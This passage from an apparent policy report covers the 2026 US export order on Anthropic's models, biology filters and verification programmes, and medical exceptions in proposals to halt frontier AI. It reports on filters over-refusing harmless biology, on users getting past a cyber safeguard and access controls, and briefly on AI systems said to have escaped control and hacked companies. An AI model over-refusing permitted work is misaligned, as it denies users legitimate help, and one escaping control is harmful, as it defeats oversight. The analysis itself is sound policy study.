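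A few days before the order, the White House had SK Telecom's access to Mythos revoked over the Anthropic partner's alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Officials also reportedly suspected a China-linked group of using the Amazon researchers' method. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

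Anthropic replied that the findings were minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tried could reproduce it. If so, this bypass added almost no harm, because a foreign intelligence service could have got the same help elsewhere. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

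But a bypass that exposes easy flaws might also expose hard ones, and Anthropic was judging its own product. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and accused the company of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and concludes that the facts were unclear. The tests Anthropic later published favour its account of the flaws in the report, but they cannot show what else a determined attacker might have got out of Fable 5.

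On the day of the order, an official gave another reason for it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. This is the head-start argument from the previous section, with the government as the defender. It supports a short restriction and an early exemption for whoever is strengthening those systems. However, according to the extract in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter applied "until further notice", so it had no expiry date.

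### A private letter

Exporters usually learn from published rules whether they need a licence. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company, in a confidential "is-informed" letter, that it needs one for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule.

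The letter to Anthropic went much further. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for it. The first was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. The second was a rule about diversion to military intelligence in specified countries. Lutnick used this rule to require a licence for every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries that the rule does not mention.

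It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Its customers send prompts and receive answers but never get a copy of the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department clearly had that power already.

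The government's best reply is that access can amount to transfer. A rival can ask a model enough questions to train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. The regulations exempt compiled programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work back to the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

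### Foreign staff inside the United States

The order also applied to releases of technology inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa usually is. Releasing controlled technology to a French engineer on such a visa in San Francisco therefore usually counts as exporting it to France. For most controlled technology, the need for a licence depends on the country, but this order covered every country, so it affected every engineer who was a foreign person.

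The legal argument for applying the order was strongest for Anthropic's own researchers, some of whom work directly with the weights. But including them was also the hardest to justify in practice, and Rozenshtein warned that the order might shut out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

The second letter allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and of the organisations in the annex to use Mythos 5. This was probably the main legal benefit of being listed. The first letter had never barred Americans, so a listed company could now use the model without sorting its staff by nationality. The wording quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* does not distinguish between nationalities, so a Chinese citizen working for a listed company could apparently use Mythos 5, while a British government agency could not.

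One reasonable argument for the exemption is that an employer's identity may be a better guide to risk than an employee's passport, because an employer can check, monitor and dismiss its staff. But that argument also undermines the original ban, which treated nationality as decisive, and it applies equally to well-run employers abroad. The letter also left the controls on Fable 5 in place. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could therefore work on the more permissive model again, but apparently still needed a licence for Fable 5, the model whose safeguards were in dispute.

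### The annex

Lutnick wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", but he did not publish the criteria for trusting them. Anthropic described the group as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That gives some idea of the purpose, but an excluded water company could not learn from it why it had been left out. About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in the month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), so the annex left out many organisations that Anthropic had already vetted.

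Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". This flexibility helps officials, who can remove one member if they learn something worrying about it without cutting off the rest. The SK Telecom case shows that they could do this even before the order, which makes it harder to see why doubts about particular partners required a worldwide ban. But a power company on the list could reorganise its security work around Mythos and then lose the model overnight, with no stated grounds to contest.

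Secret criteria are harder to defend than a changeable list. The department could have kept the detailed checks private and still published the general requirements, such as what kind of system applicants must protect and how they must control their accounts. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked what standards the department had applied, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and who could decide to restore access. Their questions, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), cover what anyone would need to know to judge the exemption.

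The lack of criteria mattered more because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. The export order may have been unrelated to this dispute, but without a published standard, no one could show that officials would have treated a competitor the same way.

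### Why the more permissive model came back first

Restoring Mythos before Fable made sense even though Mythos has fewer safeguards, because it had far fewer users and officials knew who they were. A way round Fable's safeguards is dangerous mainly because strangers can use it. Mythos partners already have permission to do much of what those safeguards block, so protection depends on choosing and monitoring the partners, which is feasible with about 100 organisations. Many of them also ran the systems that officials wanted to strengthen, so giving them access could do the most good.

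The same facts also support the opposite order. If the concern is foreign intelligence services, large infrastructure companies are obvious targets, and a stolen Mythos login would be more useful to those services than a narrow bypass of Fable. The organisations outside the annex included small security firms and software maintainers who had relied on Fable. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. They could fall back on older models, so most of them lost little individually, but small losses add up across that many people. According to Anthropic's tests, keeping Fable from them prevented almost no harm from the method in Amazon's report.

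The sequence made sense as a way to allow time for a repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. Its researchers found both versions extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary users' routine coding. If the dispute had lasted months, it would have become very hard to justify keeping the filtered model from everyone while a select group used the permissive one.

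### Allied defenders

The annex included none of the foreign organisations that Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing in early June. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, then lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Britain asked for a national exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the answer was "zero chance". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they were more likely to relax the rule for the whole world. At the G7 summit in France, leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Rose, Rinke and Payne's *Donald Trump and G7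 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

Officials had some reason to refuse an exemption for a whole country. South Korea is a US ally, but officials distrusted one of its largest telecom companies, and exempting all South Korean organisations would have restored that company's access. That is a reason to check foreign organisations one at a time, as the department did with American ones, rather than exclude them all. Excluding every foreign organisation also hurt American users, who benefit when a German or Japanese team reports a flaw in software they also use.

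Some foreign defenders did not regain access when the controls ended. Uppsala University (2026) dates the return of European access to 1 July, but on that day a European Commission spokesman still hoped to obtain Mythos through talks with Anthropic. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. That access reduced the harm to European defenders, but it also shows that a ban on one company's models could do little to keep such abilities inside the United States.

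### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the ban, President Trump signed a gentler order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

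It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Strict vetting tends to leave these organisations out. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it did not yet exist when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

OpenAI was the next company to face a restriction. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, it released the model to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials customers' names,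 and the officials replied with feedback. The eligibility criteria were again unclear.

This restriction did not depend on nationality. OpenAI called it voluntary, but it is doubtful that the company could have refused, since it had just seen the government force its main competitor's best models offline. OpenAI said from the start that it expected to release the model widely within weeks. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. The government lifted the limits in early July after testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026). Testing gave the restriction a natural end point, which the order against Anthropic lacked.

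### The terms of the withdrawal

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these commitments from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

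The department kept the right to require licences again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by another law firm, Spencer Fane, points out that the letter defines no criteria for reimposing them and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are also undisclosed. A customer deciding whether to depend on Mythos therefore cannot tell what would count as a breach, and would have no say if the department found one.

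On the day of the ban, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. The settlement instead relied on an agreement with one company. In September, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quoted the commerce secretary on why he now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked." Other developers could not tell from that statement what they would have to do to keep their own models available.

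## Biomedical research: lifting biology filters for verified scientists

The export order was about hacking, but Fable 5 also has filters for biology. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and when it returned on 1 July, the filters still made it nearly useless to biologists. The company had been far less strict a year earlier. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the filters for a 2025 model were meant to block only "the most pernicious" misuses, such as those that might cause a pandemic, and not help with every weapon that might kill people.

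The company became stricter because its models became better at biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a weapon maker help available nowhere else. The same skill would help someone developing a medicine, and the two kinds of work can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

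### What happens to a blocked question

Biology questions go through a classifier like the one for hacking. Anthropic trains it on examples based on written rules about what to allow and block. Blocked questions go to a weaker model, which is less able to help with either a treatment or a weapon. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at the June launch and Opus 5 by August.

The classifier blocks harmful and dual-use requests, plus a safety margin of questions that are very likely harmless but resemble risky ones. Anthropic made this margin very wide at launch because the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Programmers and other users outside biology got the model sooner. Biologists gained little from the early release, but they would not have had the model during a delay either.

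False blocks still stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Such an interruption matters more during a long analysis than during a single question about a blood test. According to Anthropic, all of Fable's safeguards together intervened in under 5% of sessions at launch, but that is an average over all users. Virologists would have been blocked far more often than lawyers, who might never have seen a block.

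The November models show the same pattern. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards are triggered. The filters therefore reduce performance on this test very little overall, and nearly all of the reduction is in the few fields they cover.

The loss to those fields is harder to measure. In August, Anthropic used Mythos and Opus models together to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. The models succeeded against 14 targets, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). Outside scientists could not use Anthropic's most capable model for such work at the time. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development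 are in policy and operations, where a better model helps less. A few months without Mythos probably delayed early laboratory work more than it delayed any treatment.

### The August change

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Users could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and coursework with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

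Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology and drug development. The 85% cut in blocked questions may have changed nothing for many scientists, because far more people ask about their own health than about the structure of a virus. The figure also does not measure how well the new filter stops dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how often it missed such requests with the 85% figure.

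Later that month the company offered academic laboratories new plans and up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* noted that biologists and chemists would have to spend the credits on Opus-class models for the time being. An astronomer could therefore get subsidised access to Fable, while a cancer biologist could not use it for research even if they paid full price.

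### How far a narrower filter can go

If a company narrows a filter for everyone, it doesn't have to vet anyone, and there are no privileged accounts for an attacker to steal. The change also helps patients, students, school teachers and researchers in poor countries, few of whom would apply to a vetting programme or pass it.

Narrowing the filters for everyone also narrows them for people who want to cause harm, so a company can safely unblock only topics where the answer is harmless in anyone's hands. A better classifier can shrink the safety margin by distinguishing more precisely between harmless and risky questions. Once that margin is gone, only vetting can help scientists further without also allowing dual-use requests from strangers.

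It therefore works best to narrow the filter for everyone first and then grant exceptions to verified scientists. Each harmless topic that an AI company opens to everyone gives people one fewer reason to seek special access, and the company can vet a smaller group of applicants more carefully. Granting exceptions first is also politically risky, because large drug companies and universities are the users best able to complain about a crude filter. Once they have an exception, the AI company is under less pressure to fix the filter for everyone else.

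### Three tiers of biology questions

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has built a benchmark, BioTIER, that shows where the two methods apply. Experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them by risk. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes three tiers.

| BioTIER tier | What it covers | Ordinary user | Verified researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
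| Related Biology | Harmless topics, including some close to the boundary | Answer | Answer |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Potentially risky topics with legitimate research uses | Refuse | Answer |
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Refuse | Refuse |

A narrower filter should open the first tier, and an exception for verified scientists should open the second. The third stays closed even to them. This makes vetting less critical, because someone admitted by mistake still can't get the most dangerous material.

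For each model, SecureBio reports the share of prompts from the two risky tiers that the model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. Since October, SecureBio has repeated the test regularly on models from ten developers, because safeguards change after release and published results become outdated.

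Most models were steady between 6 October and early November, but two became more permissive. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the risky ones. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, answered 97–99% of the harmless prompts throughout, but its refusals of risky prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%.

Opus 5.5's results are useful for judging Fable because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. Even after the improvement, the model failed to answer 43% of the harmless prompts, which suggests that Anthropic's filters were still blocking a lot of harmless biology in November. Ordinary users would be blocked far less often, since SecureBio deliberately included questions near the boundary. Still, Anthropic greatly reduced false blocks in one week while refusing almost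 as many risky prompts as before, so it could probably make further progress without exceptions. When it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic said it had kept reducing false blocks since Fable 5.1.

The changes in both models came from the surrounding system blocking more or less, not from the models' own refusals. SecureBio had seen the same thing earlier in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusals of risky prompts rose from 46% to 74% after release. A company can therefore tighten or loosen a filter within days, without retraining the model. This makes it practical to narrow a filter in small steps and reverse any step that goes wrong.

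Grok's results also suggest a limit to how much harm Anthropic's filters prevent, since an attacker whom Claude refuses can try a widely available model that answers a fifth of the risky prompts. But BioTIER measures only whether a model answers, so a weak or mistaken answer counts the same as an expert one. Filtering the strongest models is worthwhile as long as their answers would be much better than those of the permissive ones.

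### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its exception for biologists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. In early September the programme was open by invitation to selected US organisations, according to R&D World. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Access moved from invitation to application, as it had in cyber defence, but in about ten weeks instead of six months.

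The programme gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards than the public versions have. It is meant to allow the professional research and drug development requests that Fable sends to a weaker model. The safeguards still limit what members can ask for in biology.

Including the Opus models matters because, for designing proteins, an unfiltered Opus 5.5 would give a scientist most of the benefit of Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic gave its models 24 hours to design new proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. Both scored higher than the previous Mythos. A programme could therefore give new members Opus 5.5 first and Mythos only when their work needs it. This would reduce risk only modestly, however, because a model that is nearly as good at designing drugs may be nearly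 as good at designing something harmful. That may be why Anthropic put Fable's style of filter on Opus 5.5 too.

Vetting focuses mainly on organisations. This makes some sense in biology, because most serious work needs a laboratory, and a laboratory has an address, funders and safety staff whom a reviewer can contact. The government biosafety certificate that Wybitul suggests would add evidence that an outside body has inspected the laboratory. Each of these facts shows that an applicant can do professional research, but not what the research is for.

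Drug companies have good reason to dislike Anthropic's 30-day retention of Mythos traffic, because their questions may reveal an unpatented molecule. Anthropic's planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would store the data on the customer's own systems and run automated checks there. In the meantime, some cyber customers can keep an exemption from retention, but Anthropic mentions none for life scientists. An exemption would be harder to defend in biology because a research project can take years, and a month of its questions may look harmless even if the whole does not. Keeping records longer would help, but it would also make a leak more damaging.

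### OpenAI's Rosalind programmes

OpenAI has separate exceptions for life sciences research (GPT-Rosalind) and for protecting against biological threats (Rosalind Biodefense). Splitting them makes sense because a company working on heart disease can do most of its research without asking about pathogens, while a team preparing vaccines for future outbreaks has to ask how a virus might change to escape immunity, which an attacker would also want to know.

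A biodefence exception may need to unlock more of the dual-use tier than an exception for drug developers does, so it calls for stricter vetting and fewer members. Describing research as "biodefence" is not enough to show that a group qualifies, since a weapons programme could describe much of its research in the same way.

### The five cases of September 2026

On 10 September Anthropic published a threat report on five cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic found and stopped all five between December and August. In two of the cases, researchers wanted Claude's help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties in the laboratory, usually to learn how it might start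 a pandemic.

Anthropic concluded that "state actors of concern" were linked to significant dual-use research and routinely got around its access controls. It did not establish that anyone was building a weapon, and it said the cases were not evidence that Claude was already contributing to an imminent biological threat. It wrote that intent is difficult to determine in dual-use work, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives.

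Some of the work may have been legitimate. For decades, scientists have studied how viruses become more dangerous, sometimes with public money, and a researcher in a country that Anthropic distrusts may evade its controls just to use a better tool. It is also plausible that the work was not legitimate. According to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 annual threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in such a programme would ask many of the same questions as a public health researcher.

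The life sciences programme enrolled its first members only at the end of the period, so these five cases were not failures of the programme. They are more useful as a sample of the people an exception has to keep out. A common fear about AI and biology concerns amateurs. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought AI already made a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or would within two to three years. The experts thought the chief threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states.

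Vetting works well against amateurs, because a person with no laboratory or publications cannot easily pretend to have them. It works much less well against trained researchers backed by a state, who may have genuine degrees, a real institute and a long list of papers. A credential check would approve them for their expertise, which also makes them dangerous because they know how to use an AI model's answers.

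Anthropic concluded that access to risky biology requires "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", together with retained data. Institutional signals can help if they include who owns and funds the institute, whom it works with and whether a government could direct its research. Anthropic made these facts easier to check by starting with US organisations and involving the US government. But this puts foreign scientists at the same disadvantage that allied cyber defenders faced in June. A vaccine laboratory in Brazil or Kenya may be as trustworthy as one in Boston, and closer to the next outbreak, but harder for American officials to check.

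It would also help to review the project, not just the person. Applicants could describe their planned work, and the company could unlock only the topics that work requires, then check whether their later questions fit the description. A dishonest applicant could still invent a plausible project, but someone who claims to study heart drugs and then asks how viruses spread would stand out, whatever their qualifications.

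### Testing the model that vetted users get

Safety tests of a public model show little about the version verified scientists would use, because that version lacks some of the filters being tested. The two versions' results might differ as much as those of OpenAI's two cyber tiers, and a regulator who saw only the public version's results would not know.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends as the first of its five priorities that developers evaluate the biological risks of trusted access deployments as well as ordinary ones. Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce biological risks. The accompanying code of practice gives them wide discretion over how, and most evaluations have concentrated on standard public release.

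For a programme like Anthropic's, such an evaluation would use an account with the same permissions as a member's. Testers could measure how much more a dishonest member or a thief with a stolen login would gain than someone using the public model. They could use BioTIER's prompts for part of this, but would need to split its refusal score, which combines the two risky tiers because an ordinary user should get answers to neither. A model for verified scientists should answer the dual-use prompts and refuse the catastrophic ones, and a combined score cannot distinguish a model that does this from one that refuses at random.

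GovAI also recommends procedures for monitoring and reporting incidents after release, and a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological harm. Anthropic published its five cases voluntarily, and a competitor that found similar cases could choose not to. Unless all companies report incidents in the same way, outsiders can't compare how often the companies' access controls fail.

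Outside checks on the risk have also been limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk for relying largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. An exception needs such an assessment more than a public release does, because verified scientists use the model with fewer filters in place to limit harm if the company's estimate is wrong.

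### Does attack outpace defence more in biology than in software?

The head-start argument for exceptions in cyber defence applies poorly to biology, because people can't be patched the way software can. Discovering how a virus could escape existing immunity reveals a weakness in billions of people but does not itself protect any of them.

Turning knowledge into protection is slow even when design is fast. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome, but regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise the first vaccines until December. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing, which a better model can only partly shorten. An attacker does not need to run safety trials. The damage from a contagious pathogen also keeps growing after its release, whereas an operator can usually disconnect a hacked computer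 and restore it from a backup.

There are good arguments on the other side. Attackers in biology also face slow physical work. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and each step gives someone a chance to stop them. A working software exploit, by contrast, takes almost no effort to copy and can run immediately. Owens describes nine measures from an August report by the research organisation RAND, including disrupting access to materials and detecting signs of misuse. The report also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since a population that can contain an outbreak is a less attractive target. Better ventilation and early detection work against many pathogens, so defenders do not have to guess which one an attacker will choose.

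Software defence can also be slow, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, also told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. But the physical barriers may weaken. Guerra's team is studying whether AI agents reduce the expertise needed to make a weapon, and if they do, attackers will lose one of their main obstacles.

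Biology seems to favour the attacker less than software does before a dangerous pathogen exists, and more afterwards. A successful biological attack is harder to carry out than a cyberattack, but it could be far worse and harder to reverse. In deciding whether to make an exception, the size of the worst case matters most. On the invented figures in the first section, if each malicious user did 50,000 units of harm, the scheme would break even only if vetting let through no more than about one in every 1,000 malicious applicants. No company could show that its vetting is that good, because it would have to observe thousands of malicious applicants to measure the rate.

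Closing the most dangerous topics to everyone therefore protects people better than continually tightening vetting. It reduces the harm that any single mistake can do and has little effect on most medical researchers, whose work rarely touches those topics. The exception for the dual-use tier can then be justified by its benefits to medicine, which do not depend on staying ahead of attackers. A new heart drug is worth having whether or not anyone is trying to build a weapon, so a scientist who needs a model to design such a drug has a stronger claim to access than the head-start argument alone could give.

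Some of the riskiest resources are outside these programmes. Guerra was more concerned about open biological tools and data than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already guard, and proposed tiers of access so that legitimate scientists could still reach the datasets most prone to misuse. Refusals by a general-purpose model do not help much if a free specialised tool will do the same work. No one can withdraw a dataset once thousands of people have copied it, so tiered access would mainly protect data that laboratories have not yet produced.

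## Medical and safety exceptions in plans to halt frontier AI

The exceptions for cyber defenders and biologists cover the use of existing models, whereas an exception to a halt on frontier AI would let someone train a new model that nobody else is allowed to build.

Vetting deals with malicious users, but many supporters of a halt also fear what the models might do by themselves. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental work. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked into other companies. Vetting the developer does little about this risk, because a cancer institute with entirely honest staff could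 also lose control of a model, and might have less experience in preventing it.

The test in the first section was based on the assumption that harm comes from malicious users and diversion, but here an honest user can cause it too. Suppose a training run has a benefit b and a probability p of producing a model that escapes control and does harm H. Allowing the run makes sense only if b > pH. If a medical model would save a million lives, and losing control of it would kill all eight billion people, p must be below 1 in 8,000. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate p that precisely for a new frontier model. But p is surely far smaller for a model that reads only protein sequences. An exception to a halt should therefore depend more on what the model will be able to do than on who trains it.

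### Why supporters of a halt want exceptions

Much of the case against a halt is medical. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits it would delay. Supporters of a halt need an answer to this, because if a ban appears to block cures, patients and their doctors will campaign against it, and a government might abandon the whole ban to satisfy them.

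How much medicine would lose depends on how long the halt lasts. A six-month halt would probably delay few treatments, because trials and manufacturing are slow anyway. But some supporters want a far longer one. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Many treatments could be lost in that time, so the people who want the longest halt most need a medical exception.

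Safety exceptions have a different justification, which is that a halt is supposed to give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, and they need models to study. Such an exception serves the purpose of the restriction, like the EU's allowance for people who test whether AI systems comply with its ban on generating abuse material. But a safety exception is also easy to exploit. The most informative experiments may need models close to the dangerous ones, and a company that wanted to keep improving its models could describe much of that work as safety research.

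### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. Its draft treaty accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article IV of the treaty sets rules for training runs according to their total computation. Below, 1e22 means a 1 followed by 22 zeros.

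| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 1e22 FLOP | No oversight or approval |
| 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | Developer's country reports it in advance; inspectors may monitor and pause it |
| Above 1e24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 1e23 FLOP | Banned |

For a training run in the monitored range, the treaty's international agency receives the training code and an estimate of the computation, and its staff can examine the data under supervision. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although it can extend that period. Inspectors can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and can stop the run if they see worrying abilities.

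Under the draft, the agency's Executive Council can make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities". The Director-General must consider the methods safe in each case. An exception may allow a run above 1e24 FLOP under oversight, or create a presumption that the agency will approve runs in the monitored range.

The MIRI draft names self-driving vehicles alongside medicine and safety. A driving system cannot design a better AI, however well it drives, so the named fields seem to be examples of work that developers can do with narrow models. The protection comes from the finding that the work is safe, which the EU AI Act does not require before it excludes military or scientific systems. But the MIRI draft sets no upper limit on the size of an excepted run and no expiry date. The council and the Director-General could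 approve a medical run a thousand times larger than the ban allows if they were persuaded it was safe.

MIRI published a fuller version in November 2025, which appeared in conference proceedings the following July as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). MIRI's *Summary* of that version says the exception covers specialised training runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". It adds the word "narrow" and does not mention self-driving vehicles. A separate article permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, but restricts research that would push general AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

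The fuller version also changes who decides. A technical body would authorise the specialised runs, but members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could veto its decisions. Each government could therefore block the other's medical projects. The veto would help if one side used a hospital as cover for a military programme, but either side could also use it to delay a cancer model for leverage in a trade dispute. Without published criteria, nobody could tell whether a veto was for security or for leverage.

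A lot of medical AI would need no exception. The agreement would track clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, and MIRI thinks a well-funded university laboratory has about that many. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 1e22 FLOP and about five years to perform 1e24. A university hospital could therefore train a small model without telling anyone. Training a model large enough to be banned would take too long unless the hospital used a facility that inspectors already monitor.

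### PauseAI and the Sanders–Casar bill

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a halt that excludes narrow AI systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The halt would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters, used more than 1e25 FLOP in training, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

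This is simpler than a vote on each project, and a medical developer wouldn't need to persuade any foreign government. But someone must still decide which systems are narrow, and the proposal doesn't define the term. It would also require approval for new training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. Many biology models are larger than that, so their developers might still have to apply to an international agency even though the ban wouldn't cover their models.

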